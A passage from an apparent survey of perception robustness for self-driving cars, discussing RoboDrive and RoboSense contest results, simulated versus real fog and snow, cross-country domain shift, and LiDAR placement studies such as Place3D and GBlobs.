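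Researchers have continued to work on frequency-based augmentation. *Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection from a Single Source*, published in 2025, combines it with a training objective that encourages consistent features across neighbouring camera views.

### What the winners had in common

Kong and colleagues single out strong data augmentation, the use of several frames, and large pre-trained backbones. Losing teams may have used the same techniques, so this is more a description of the entries than a test of what worked. The best evidence comes from the teams that measured the effect of each of their changes separately.

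*Models and Data Enhancements for Robust Map Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Huang and Tian, 2024) describes the winning map model. Huang and Tian started by retraining the baseline, BEVerse.

| Change, added to those above it | mIoU |
|---|---|
| BEVerse, retrained | 20.4 |
| Use only the current frame | 23.5 |
| Train the depth estimates on LiDAR measurements | 25.0 |
| Augment the images | 36.3 |
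| Also train the model to mark map elements in the camera images | 36.7 |
| Use a larger backbone and train for longer | 40.9 |
| Average the predictions for three image sizes | 41.3 |
| Merge predictions from 20 earlier and 20 later frames | 48.8 |

Augmentation brought the largest gain, 11.3 points. One of its main components was shuffling 10–40% of the pixels in an image, which produces a noise-like effect using only the image's own colours. The team combined this with colour changes and blanked-out areas, then blended several altered copies with the original, a method called AugMix.

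The method in the last row relies on later frames, which a moving car doesn't have. Road markings don't move, so predictions from when the car was closest to them can replace less accurate ones made from farther away. If these are the labelled frames of nuScenes, which come twice a second, the method uses frames from up to ten seconds in the future. It could help a company that draws maps from recordings, but not a car that needs the map while driving. SafeDrive-SSR would have won without it, since 41.3 is still well above the runner-up's 34.5.

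ViewFormer, which won the occupancy track, also had an offline extension that plays the video backwards to use later frames. Kong and colleagues don't say how much this extension added to its score.

Evidence is mixed on whether using past frames helps models under corruption. Huang and Tian found that BEVerse scored about three points higher under corruption without them. *Team Samsung-RAL* (2024), the third-place team's report, reports the opposite for a model also built on BEVerse. The two teams may have trained their models or merged the frames differently. In RoboBEV, too, using past frames helped some models under corruption but made others lose a larger share of their scores.

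Most of the winning entries used large backbones. All three map teams used a Swin Transformer, and the two best depth teams used DINOv2. Huang and Tian gained 4.2 points with a larger backbone, but they also trained for twice as long. HIT-AIIA, the depth winner, also denoised and equalised the test images before estimating depth, so its low error is not due to the backbone alone.

The winning detector, SOLOFusion, beat a query-based runner-up even though it estimates depth explicitly, a design that RoboBEV found less robust. With good pre-training and a long history of frames, a depth-based model can evidently compete.

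In the fusion track, the top two teams built on CMT, the most robust detector in *MultiCorrupt*. All three winning teams also trained with simulated sensor faults. The winner thinned out the point clouds and hid parts of the images, and the third-place team masked images and removed LiDAR data. This appears to conflict with the ban, since the test included missing points and missing beams. Kong and colleagues describe these methods without explaining why they were allowed. The fusion scores may therefore partly measure how well the detectors handle faults they were trained on.

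### More robust, or just more accurate?

The official results don't include scores on clean data, so readers can't tell gains in robustness from gains in overall accuracy. *MVE* (Kang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the missing scores for the runner-up in camera detection. Three members of that team, Dong, Kang and Wei, also helped create the suite of 27 corruptions.

| Detector | Clean NDS (nuScenes validation set) | NDS in the contest |
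|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, the baseline | 51.7 | 22.8 |
| RayDN, the team's starting point | 62.4 | 42.9 |
| After training with a modified AugMix | 62.3 | 48.8 |
| After adding DeepAug | 61.9 | 50.2 |

Standard AugMix overlapped with the test corruptions, so Kang and colleagues kept only pixel shuffling and random changes to hue and saturation. DeepAug passes images through another neural network whose inner workings have been randomly altered, which makes the images look odd without changing their content.

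The finished detector beats BEVFormer by 10.2 points on clean data and by 27.4 in the contest, so better clean accuracy cannot fully explain its contest lead. In RoboBEV, by contrast, Sparse4D's large lead on clean data vanished under corruption.

Most of the gain, 20.1 points, came with the choice of RayDN over BEVFormer. The augmented training added another 7.3 points while the clean score fell by half a point, which makes it the clearest gain in robustness in the contest. The augmented versions also trained for longer, 56 passes through the data instead of 24, but if the extra training alone had improved the detector, its clean score would probably have risen too.

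The clean and contest scores come from different sets of scenes, so dividing one by the other does not give a proper resilience rate. Cao and colleagues also report no clean score for the winner, DeepVision. Their results therefore cannot show whether the winning detector or the runner-up was more robust relative to its own clean accuracy.

### Different scenes for different corruptions

The official tables list a score for each corruption, but these scores probably cover different streets. DeepVision, for example, scored 71.2 NDS under Gaussian noise and 36.7 in fog, and part of that gap may come from the streets rather than the corruptions.

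RoboDrive's published software for the occupancy track uses a separate subset of scenes for each corruption. The detection scores suggest that the detection track did the same. The runner-up scored 70.6 under Gaussian noise, above its clean score of 61.9, and noise does not make a detector better. All nine listed teams and the baseline also scored higher in low light than in brightened images, whereas in RoboBEV, which applied every corruption to the same scenes, brightness did the least damage and darkness was among the worst conditions.

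The contest therefore can't show that fog is harder than noise, or how much either one reduces accuracy. Comparisons between teams under the same corruption are still fair, because every team was tested on the same images. DeepVision led the runner-up by 1.9 points overall, and more than half of that lead came from zoom blur, where it scored 37.1 to the runner-up's 18.8. The runner-up did better in five conditions, including fog and motion blur. A different selection of corruptions could easily have changed the order.

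Teams could also have tuned their models to the test set. Cao, Kang, Huang and their colleagues all report scores on the contest's test data for several versions of their models. If they used these scores to choose which version to submit, the final results somewhat overstate how well the models would do on new data, even though no one trained on the test images.

### The successor: RoboSense 2025

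RoboDrive tested only driving, and its camera tracks mainly changed the quality of the images. Its successor, the RoboSense Challenge, took place in 2025 with IROS, another large robotics conference, and covered more kinds of change and more kinds of robot. Kong and colleagues report that 143 teams took part from 85 institutions (66 universities and 19 companies) in 16 countries, and they describe 23 winning solutions.

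RoboSense again had five tracks, two phases, hidden test sets and a baseline for each track. The first track asked vision-language models to answer questions about driving scenes, sometimes from damaged images, and the second had robots move among people indoors. The third tested detectors on LiDARs in new positions. The fourth matched text descriptions with views from drones and satellites, and the fifth moved 3D detectors from cars to drones and four-legged robots.

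The contest and an unrelated dataset that Su and colleagues published in 2025 are both called RoboSense, so a score "on RoboSense" can refer to either one.

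## Do simulated corruptions predict failures in real conditions?

Software produced almost all the fog, snow and sensor damage in the tests described so far. Simulation is cheap, and it gives every damaged frame a matching clean one. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the well-known LiDAR datasets lack such pairs. Real fog is also hard to collect because it comes unpredictably. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) notes that foggy streets tend to be emptier, which leaves fewer cars and people to label in each image.

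A model that stays accurate in simulated fog may not stay accurate in real fog. Simulated tests might rank models correctly but give the wrong estimate of how much accuracy each one loses. Training on simulated fog might improve accuracy on real foggy roads, or only in simulated fog.

### Model rankings in simulated and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the rankings for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as road, person, sky and so on. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from the 2015 UNet to the 2023 InternImage. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in ordinary weather in and around Germany. Each model then faced two test sets:

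1. Cityscapes validation images with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the middle of the five severities. Earlier work had found the lowest severity too weak and the highest too strong.
2. ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

The team then calculated how closely the two sets of mIoU scores agreed across models.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
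|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The simulated snow doesn't look much like real snow, yet it predicts the ranking in real snow well. Simulated frost, which is a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicts results in real fog better than simulated fog does. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter and ImageNet-C has no corruption for darkness. It has none for rain either, so the study has no separate figure for rain.

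These are Pearson correlations. If model i scores s(i) on simulated images and t(i) on real ones, then

r = Σ (s(i) − mean s) × (t(i) − mean t) / √[ Σ (s(i) − mean s)² × Σ (t(i) − mean t)² ]

The formula subtracts the averages, so the overall level of the scores doesn't affect the correlation. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would still be 1. When the correlation is high, a carmaker can therefore use simulated scores to judge which models are likely to do better in real snow, but not whether any of them is good enough to drive in it.

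Overall accuracy may also explain part of the agreement. A modern network tends to beat an old one on any set of street images, damaged or not, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same group, found some correlation between models' clean scores and their worst scores under corruption. Suppose that clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with both the simulated and the real scores. The correlation between those two among equally accurate models would then be only

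(0.76 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.33

The 0.8 is made up for illustration, since Agnihotri and colleagues don't report this calculation. Comparing what fraction of its clean score each model keeps would have been a better test of robustness.

The low correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for fog runs from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the result is compatible with no relationship. For snow, the interval is roughly 0.72 to 0.94.

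The results of Agnihotri and colleagues support using simulation to weed out weak models before more expensive tests on real data. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions, because it took real images from ACDC to show that simulated snow is a good guide and simulated fog a poor one.

Adverse conditions remain hard even for a model trained on real images of them. *ACDC* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that its best supervised model reached 75.0% IoU on ACDC, compared with 80.4% on Cityscapes. Training on ACDC together with normal-condition images improved results in both adverse and normal conditions.

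### RoboBEV's checks on its own images

Xie and colleagues checked the realism of RoboBEV's corruptions in two ways. They first compared the distribution of pixel values in simulated and real bad-weather images and found similar trends. This is weak evidence because the distribution doesn't record where the pixels are, so damage such as motion blur barely changes it. They also list one of the comparison sets, Foggy Cityscapes, as real data, although its fog is simulated.

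They then trained the single-camera detector FCOS3D with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it on real night and rain scenes from nuScenes.

| Training data → test data | NDS, ordinary training | NDS, with simulated corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Day → day | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| Day → night | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| Dry → dry | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Dry → rain | 0.320 | 0.330 |

The detector still finds almost nothing in the dark, despite the 46% improvement in NDS at night that Xie and colleagues take as evidence that their images are realistic. Its mAP rises from 1.6% to 2.7%, compared with about 30% by day. Putting the published errors into the NDS formula shows that better detection accounts for only about an eighth of the NDS gain. Most of the rest comes from better estimates of size and attributes for the few objects the detector does find.

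A larger gain would not have proved realism either. Pixel shuffling helped models in the RoboDrive contest, and it looks nothing like weather.

The check covers darkness and rain but not a change of city, even though nuScenes includes two.

### Training camera detectors on simulated fog

Mohamed and Huang ran a much larger training test. They simulated fog on 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in the United States, and trained detectors that draw 2D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. For real fog, they used 1,140 labelled camera images from the dataset introduced by *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019). The table gives the mAP of one detector, Faster R-CNN.

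| Training images | Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 31.9% | 6.3% |
| Simulated fog, 50–300 m visibility | 31.9% | 5.9% |

Training on simulated fog raises scores by more than five points in simulated fog but doesn't raise them in real fog. An older simulation, Multifog KITTI, didn't help either, as the score was 6.0% whether the training images were clear or foggy.

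The simulated fog may still be useful. The real images come from Europe and from different cameras, and those differences may be the main reason the detector scores only 6.5%. If so, even perfect fog in the training data would help little. A score on clear images from the same European dataset would have helped separate the effect of fog from that of the new location and cameras, but Mohamed and Huang don't report one.

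They also asked 22 people to compare their fog with that of Multifog KITTI on the same 20 scenes. People judged the new fog more realistic in 93% of comparisons. However, detectors pretrained on Multifog KITTI before training on real fog scored slightly higher than those pretrained on the new fog, though the difference was within the noise. Detectors evidently rely on different cues than people do, which fits the result for simulated snow in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues.

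Real foggy images were far more useful. A detector trained on only about 800 of them scored 25.5% on held-out ones. Training it first on the large simulated Waymo sets lowered the score to between 24.5% and 24.9% at the usual learning rate. At ten times that rate, the score rose to between 25.7% and 26.1%, and starting from Multifog KITTI raised it to 26.7%. But Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, which probably inflates these small gains.

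The evidence for LiDAR is more favourable. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis et al., 2021) reported that training on simulated fog significantly improved detection in real fog from the same European dataset. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani et al., 2026) found that, for snow and rain, detectors trained on its simulated data performed about as well as those trained on real data. *WILD SAM* (2026), which combines simulated weather with unlabelled real recordings, also reports better results in real bad weather. LiDAR simulators have the advantage of working with measured distances, whereas camera simulators usually have to estimate them, but none of these studies tests whether this explains the difference.

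### Real fog in LiDAR data

Simulated fog can be useful for training LiDAR detectors even when it is a poor way to test them. In *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same detectors in simulated fog on KITTI and in real fog from the DENSE dataset, also called Seeing Through Fog, which was recorded over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. The real test used 442 foggy samples with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. All the detectors were trained on KITTI and scored by average precision on cars.

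| Detector | KITTI, clear | KITTI, simulated fog | DENSE, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 78.4 | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| PointRCNN | 80.6 | 72.1 | 28.6 |
| SECOND | 81.6 | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| Part-A² | 82.5 | 71.6 | 21.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| Focals Conv-F (with camera) | 85.9 | 44.6 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion (with camera) | 85.1 | 73.4 | 31.9 |

PV-RCNN scores best in simulated fog, keeping 94% of its clear-weather score, but worst of the five LiDAR-only detectors in real fog. DiffFusion, a new method from He and colleagues, repairs the images and point clouds before combining them. In simulated fog it scores 29 points higher than Focals Conv-F, the detector it builds on. In real fog it scores best, but only slightly higher than SECOND, a simpler detector that uses no camera.

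He et al. attribute the low scores on DENSE to the difference between simulated and real fog. But KITTI and DENSE also differ in their vehicles, roads and LiDAR, and the paper gives no clear-weather scores on DENSE. The table shows that scores in simulated fog on KITTI predicted performance on DENSE poorly, but not how much of the drop came from the fog.

Real fog is patchy, but simulators such as that of Hahner and colleagues assume the same fog for every laser beam. Simulated fog therefore weakens the echoes from two equally reflective objects at the same distance by the same fraction, whereas a real fog bank may hide only half of a car.

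In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded this effect with a LiDAR that stores the whole returning signal instead of only its strongest peaks. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres from the sensor, released fog in front of the cars with a fog machine, and collected 7,527 foggy frames. They also scanned each scene without fog, which provides paired real data that ordinary recordings lack.

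For each beam that hit a car, the team compared the echo's strength with and without fog. In the hardest recordings, the average echo fell below 40% of its fog-free strength. The car's echo was then among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams, and among the two strongest for 25.5%. Ordinary LiDARs usually output only two or three peaks per beam, so most of the car would be missing from the data a detector receives. Fog from a machine in a car park may not behave like natural fog, but the recordings show how a nearby car can vanish in a way that a model of uniform fog would not predict.

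### Real snow can reverse the trend

Heavier snow generally worsens detection in simulations, but Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found the opposite in real LiDAR recordings. They tested five detectors on WADS-3D, a new set of 4,100 labelled frames from snowy northern Michigan, and on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset. They sorted the frames by the number of laser points from falling snow, and average precision on cars tended to rise with that number on both datasets.

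When Yang and Bos removed the snow points from WADS-3D, average precision rose by 6.7% on average, though the same filter made almost no difference on CADC. Average precision was still higher in snowier frames after filtering, so something other than the falling snow must have made the cars in those frames easier to find.

Whether a detector finds a car seems to depend mainly on the number of laser points on the car. On WADS-3D, point count and distance together accounted for 40–50% of the importance in a statistical model that predicted which cars the detectors would find. Snowfall accounted for less than 3%. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes cars larger and their surfaces less mirror-like, so they return more laser light. They haven't tested this explanation, and differences in traffic or roads on snowy days could also contribute. Simulators usually add falling snow but no settled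 snow on cars, so they can't reproduce such an effect.

The filtering result gives a rough idea of how much harm the false points do, although a filter can't restore the points that snowflakes blocked. The result conflicts with the simulated tests by Li and colleagues, in which deleting stray points made detection worse even in snow. The two teams used different filters, and the benefit on WADS-3D may depend on the very heavy snow in that dataset.

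Merging datasets can make it hard to separate the effect of weather from the effect of the sensor. Yang and Bos cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues that found vehicle detection up to 50% worse in heavy snow, but that work merged four datasets with different LiDARs, so some of the loss may have come from the sensors rather than the snow.

### From one country to another

Detectors can fail in a new country even in good weather. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five driving datasets to a common format and trained LiDAR detectors on each. The datasets were KITTI, from around Karlsruhe in Germany; Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, from American cities; and nuScenes.

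PointRCNN scored 67.9 on Waymo when trained on Waymo and 12.3 when trained on KITTI. These scores are average precision for cars up to 70 metres away, and a detection counts only if the predicted and true 3D boxes overlap by at least 70%. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap rule on KITTI, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

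The detector trained on KITTI scored poorly on Waymo mainly because cars in the United States are larger than those in Germany. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. A LiDAR scans a car from only one side, so the detector has to estimate the car's full size based on the cars it trained on. Correcting the sizes of the detected cars, while leaving their positions and headings unchanged, raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0.

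An engineer in a new country doesn't know the size of each car, but can find the average from sales or registration data. Wang and colleagues used the averages in a correction that they call statistical normalisation:

1. Subtract the average height, width and length of cars in the training data from the averages in the new country.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car box in the training data.
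3. Stretch or shrink the laser points in each box to fit its new size.
4. Continue training the detector on the altered scenes.

| Method | KITTI → Waymo | Waymo → KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Add the size difference to the predicted boxes | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Statistical normalisation | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 labelled scenes from the new dataset | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| Training on the new dataset | 67.9 | 68.9 |

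Resizing the predicted boxes works badly because the detector already adjusts them a little for larger or smaller cars, so adding the full average difference overcorrects.

The strict overlap rule makes the problem look especially severe. The KITTI detector scored 12.3 on Waymo under that rule, but 43.9 when boxes were compared from above, ignoring height. Under the centre-distance rule of nuScenes, a box of the wrong size could still count as correct.

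The move from KITTI to DENSE may have lowered scores more than the fog did. PointRCNN trained on KITTI lost 8 points in simulated fog on that dataset, but with no fog added, it scored 56 points less on Waymo than a version trained on Waymo. Car size probably mattered less on DENSE, though, because He and colleagues required an overlap of only 50%.

Newer results suggest that changes of place and dataset still cause serious problems. Mohamed and Huang's detector, trained on clear-weather Waymo images, scored 33.5% on clear Waymo images but 6.5% on foggy European ones. Abou Haidar and colleagues found that their LiDAR segmentation models performed badly in Paris even with the same LiDAR as in training. Many later methods adapt to a new dataset through self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions.

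Car size explains less of the loss when the LiDARs differ greatly. The 32-beam LiDAR of nuScenes puts about a tenth as many points on each car as Waymo's sensors. Even on the easiest cars, a detector trained on nuScenes and corrected for car size scored only 35.6 on KITTI, compared with 58.7 after fine-tuning on ten KITTI scenes and 82.5 for a detector trained on KITTI. Yet in bird's-eye view, the nuScenes detector scored higher on Waymo (68.2) than on nuScenes (40.7). Wang and colleagues concluded that a good sensor matters more when a detector is in use than during training.

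## Moving the LiDAR on the vehicle: Place3D and a 2025 contest

A detector can lose much of its accuracy when the LiDAR's mounting position changes, even if the country, weather and type of LiDAR stay the same.

### What a new position changes

Height affects how much of the road a LiDAR covers. If its lowest beam points 24.8 degrees below the horizontal, that beam reaches flat ground at a distance of

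height / tan(24.8°)

which is 4.8 metres for a sensor 2.2 metres up and 6.1 metres for one 2.8 metres up. The higher sensor has a better view over parked cars but leaves a larger blind area around the vehicle. The vehicle's own body blocks beams too. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, note that a single roof LiDAR on a box-shaped bus would leave large blind spots low down along the sides and at the rear.

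The sensor's position also determines where the points land. Sixteen beams spread evenly over 26.8 degrees produce rows of points about 60 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres. Only two or three rows land on a pedestrian there, and raising the sensor by 30 centimetres can move a row from the chest to the head.

The coordinates can change as well. If the software measures height from the LiDAR and the LiDAR moves up by 0.6 metres, the road and every car on it appear 0.6 metres lower. Researchers commonly correct for this by shifting whole datasets up or down, according to *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025). The shift does not correct for changes in blind spots or the pattern of points.

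### Place3D: comparing layouts in simulation

*Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents Place3D, a benchmark built to find out which LiDAR layouts work best. The team used the CARLA driving simulator, where a virtual car can drive the same routes with different sensors. The car carries four 16-beam LiDARs above its roof. The team chose this low resolution to make differences between layouts easier to detect.

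Five of the seven standard layouts are modelled on those of self-driving companies, and the other two are variants with tilted sensors. Each layout has 11,200 frames for training and 2,400 for testing, plus test frames with six of the corruptions from *Robo3D*.

Training a model for every possible layout would take too long, so Li and colleagues devised a score, M-SOG, that needs no trained model:

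1. Divide the space around the car into small cubes, and record how often each cube contains each class, such as car, road or empty space, over many simulated frames.
2. Compute the entropy of each cube, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of frames in which the cube contains class c.
3. Trace the beams of a proposed layout to find the cubes they pass through.
4. Average the entropy of those cubes and put a minus sign in front.

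A cube that is always empty has an entropy of 0, and one that holds a car in half the frames and is otherwise empty has an entropy of 0.69. Higher M-SOG scores (closer to zero) are better. As written, the formula gives higher scores to layouts whose beams pass through predictable cubes, although a sensor might seem most useful where the contents are hard to predict. Li and colleagues justify the score as a measure of information gain, but the better argument for it is that it tracks accuracy. On undamaged data, M-SOG ranks the tilted line, the square, the tilted pyramid and the optimised layout in the same order as their average segmentation scores. The relationship is weaker on corrupted data.

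The team then searched for better layouts with CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method that works by repeated sampling:

1. Draw a batch of layouts at random, each with a position and roll angle for all four LiDARs.
2. Score each layout with M-SOG, with a penalty for breaking physical limits such as the distance between sensors.
3. Move the centre of the random draw towards the best layouts, and widen it in the directions that brought improvement.
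4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much better the best possible layout could be. The limit includes the full gap between the best and worst scores on the search grid, so it guarantees little.

### Results in clean and adverse conditions

The scores below average the published results for four segmentation models and four detectors. Each model was trained and tested on the same layout. The team ran the search separately for each task, so the last row covers two layouts.

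| Layout | Segmentation, clean (mIoU) | Segmentation, corrupted | Cars, clean (AP) | Cars, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line across the roof, all at 2.2 m | 63.9 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 24.6 |
| Square, all at 2.2 m | 65.8 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Pyramid, 2.2 to 2.6 m | 66.6 | 42.1 | 52.2 | 28.5 |
| Central column, 2.2 to 2.8 m | 69.1 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
| Optimised | 71.1 | 48.0 | 53.4 | 29.2 |

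The optimised layouts have the best averages, but on clean data they beat the central column by only 2.0 points in segmentation and 0.9 on cars. Part of that lead may come from height alone, because the optimised sensors sit almost 2.7 metres up on average, higher than in any standard layout. When Li and colleagues fixed all the sensors at 2.2 metres, their optimised layout averaged 67.2 in segmentation, better than the square but worse than the column.

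Staggered heights probably help because the sensors' rows of points interleave. At 20 metres, one sensor's rows are 60 centimetres apart. Sensors whose heights differ by 20 centimetres fill much of that gap, while sensors at equal heights hit nearly the same places. However, a tower of LiDARs makes a car uglier and less aerodynamic.

The best layout also depends on the task and the weather. The central column is second best for cars but worst for pedestrians, with an average of 26.9 against 30.0 for the optimised layout. In snow, the segmentation model MinkUNet scores 17.6 with the optimised layout, the lowest of the eight layouts, and 35.5 with the line. When the search used corrupted data instead, the average segmentation score under corruption rose from 48.0 to 49.5, but the clean score fell from 71.1 to 68.5.

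The results come from one set of four spinning LiDARs in a simulator that doesn't reproduce how laser light behaves on glass. These results are stronger evidence for staggering the heights of sparse sensors than for any exact set of coordinates.

### The RoboSense placement track

One track of the 2025 RoboSense Challenge used simulated data from Place3D to test whether a detector can handle new LiDAR layouts or whether each layout needs its own detector. Teams got 8,000 labelled frames from four known layouts for training and validation. The test used 10,000 frames from six other layouts, whose sensor positions the organisers kept secret.

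The baseline, BEVFusion-L (the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion), scored 87.9 mAP on fixed layouts and 63.0 on varied ones in tests by the runner-up team, Point Loom. Place3D trained a separate detector for each of its eight layouts, and the same design scored between 49.2 and 53.0 on cars in all of them. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but changing the layout between training and use seems to matter far more than which layout is chosen.

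| Team | mAP | NDS | Main changes to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.784 | 0.657 | Describes local shapes, merges sweeps, test-time augmentation |
| Point Loom | 0.765 | 0.688 | Merges sweeps, mixes layouts in training, test-time augmentation |
| Smartqiu | 0.743 | 0.683 | Merges sweeps, mixes layouts in training |
| DZT328 | 0.726 | 0.651 | Rebuilds each point cloud as if from one standard layout |
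| seu_zwk | 0.724 | 0.655 | Combines points, voxels and top-down features over time |
| Baseline | 0.605 | 0.538 | – |

Test-time augmentation runs a detector on several altered copies of a scan and merges the results. The winner gained 17.9 points over the baseline, a relative improvement of about 30%. Kong and colleagues report an 18% relative improvement, apparently mistaking percentage points for a percentage.

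LRP won on mAP, which decided the ranking, but the runner-up had the higher NDS. LRP had trained its detector for mAP, with very little weight on errors in size and heading, and the detector did not predict speed at all. With the runner-up's speed error, LRP would have led on NDS too. All the listed entries did poorly on heading, with average errors of more than 1 radian, when random guesses would be wrong by about 1.57. Kong and colleagues don't explain why.

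### How GBlobs works

Most LiDAR detectors receive the x, y and z coordinates of every point. In training, a detector can learn that cars usually appear at certain heights and distances, and come to rely on position more than shape. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in their contest report, also called *GBlobs*, describe this as a "geometric shortcut". It fails when the sensor moves and cars appear at other coordinates. Their method, which won the track for LRP, replaces the coordinates with a description of local shape:

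1. Divide the point cloud into small cells, here 7.5 centimetres wide and long and 20 centimetres high.
2. Compute the mean position of the N points in each cell: μ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ
3. Compute their covariance: C = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ
4. Give the network the covariance and a mean measured within the cell, in place of the coordinates.

The covariance is a 3 × 3 table that records how far the points spread in each direction and whether they slope. Points on a flat car door, for example, spread in two directions and hardly at all in the third. Together, the mean and covariance define a Gaussian "blob", hence the name. The network can still locate a car on the map because each cell keeps its position in the grid.

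A three-point example shows why the covariance does not depend on position. It uses two dimensions, distance and height in centimetres, and moves the cloud 10 metres away and 60 centimetres down.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 3) | (1000, −60), (1002, −60), (1001, −57) |
| Mean | (1, 1) | (1001, −59) |
| Differences from the mean | (−1, −1), (1, −1), (0, 2) | (−1, −1), (1, −1), (0, 2) |
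| Variance in distance | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Variance in height | (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of distance and height | (1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0 | 0 |

When the cloud shifts, every point and the mean move by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. But moving a real LiDAR also changes which parts of each object the beams strike, and tilting it rotates the points, which changes their covariance. GBlobs therefore removes only one cause of the loss in performance.

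The method also needs several points per cell, because a single point has a covariance of zero. In nuScenes, 94% of the occupied cells contain only one or two points. On the contest's validation data, the GBlobs detector was better than a standard one up to about 28 metres and then rapidly got worse. The team therefore used GBlobs for objects within 30 metres and a standard detector beyond that. Each detector processes ten altered copies of every scan, so each result takes 20 network runs, which may be too slow for a moving car.

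In the earlier paper, Malić and colleagues tested the idea on real recordings. They trained the detector Voxel R-CNN on nuScenes with different inputs and tested it on nuScenes and KITTI.

| Input to the network | mAP on nuScenes | mAP on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| Coordinates and covariance | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| Local mean | 21.8 | 36.0 |
| Covariance | 21.1 | 37.6 |
| Local mean and covariance (GBlobs) | 21.9 | 37.6 |

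Most of the gain comes from removing the coordinates. Adding the covariance while keeping the coordinates helps little, and a much simpler local description does nearly as well as the full method.

The same change raised the average precision on cars from 19.3 to 78.8 for a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. Wang and colleagues had traced most of the accuracy lost between datasets to the smaller cars in Germany, and their size correction brought a different detector to 47.1. GBlobs used no information about German cars, so reliance on coordinates may have been a larger part of the problem than Wang and colleagues' tests suggested. The two datasets differ in country and sensor type as well as sensor position, so these results don't isolate the effect of placement.

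### General accuracy or robustness to placement?

A higher score on unseen layouts could simply mean a better detector overall. The best way to tell is to compare the gains on known and unseen layouts. In the winner's report, Malić and colleagues say that on known layouts GBlobs raised mAP from 87.9 to 89.6 and test-time augmentation raised it to 90.7. But the baseline's six class scores average 88.9, so the gain from GBlobs may be only 0.7 points. Malić and colleagues say the benefit is larger on unseen layouts but give no figures.

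Point Loom's full method gained 2.5 points on fixed layouts, from 87.9 to 90.4, and 11.6 on varied ones, from 63.0 to 74.6. The larger gain on varied layouts suggests that the method improves robustness, though a detector that already scores 87.9 has little room to improve. The method removed 21% of the remaining error on fixed layouts and 31% on varied ones. Even with it, the detector scores almost 16 points lower on varied layouts.

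Smartqiu gained most from merging several sweeps, which raised mAP on the unseen layouts from 0.605 to 0.729. Mixing the known layouts in training added only 0.014 more. Merging probably helps because the car moves between sweeps, so the beams fill in gaps and the pattern of points depends less on where the sensors are mounted. Mixing may have added little because the four known layouts provided too little variety.

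LRP also merged ten sweeps. It finished 4.1 points ahead of Smartqiu, but that lead also reflects test-time augmentation and differences in training, so GBlobs probably accounts for only a small part of the 17.9-point gain over the baseline.

DZT328's method, PlaceRecover, seems to trade general accuracy for robustness. It uses a network to rebuild each point cloud as it would look from the central column of LiDARs, then runs an ordinary detector. It scored 0.807 on the validation data, where other teams reported 0.879 for the baseline, but beat the baseline by 12 points on the unseen layouts.

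### A test on real vehicles

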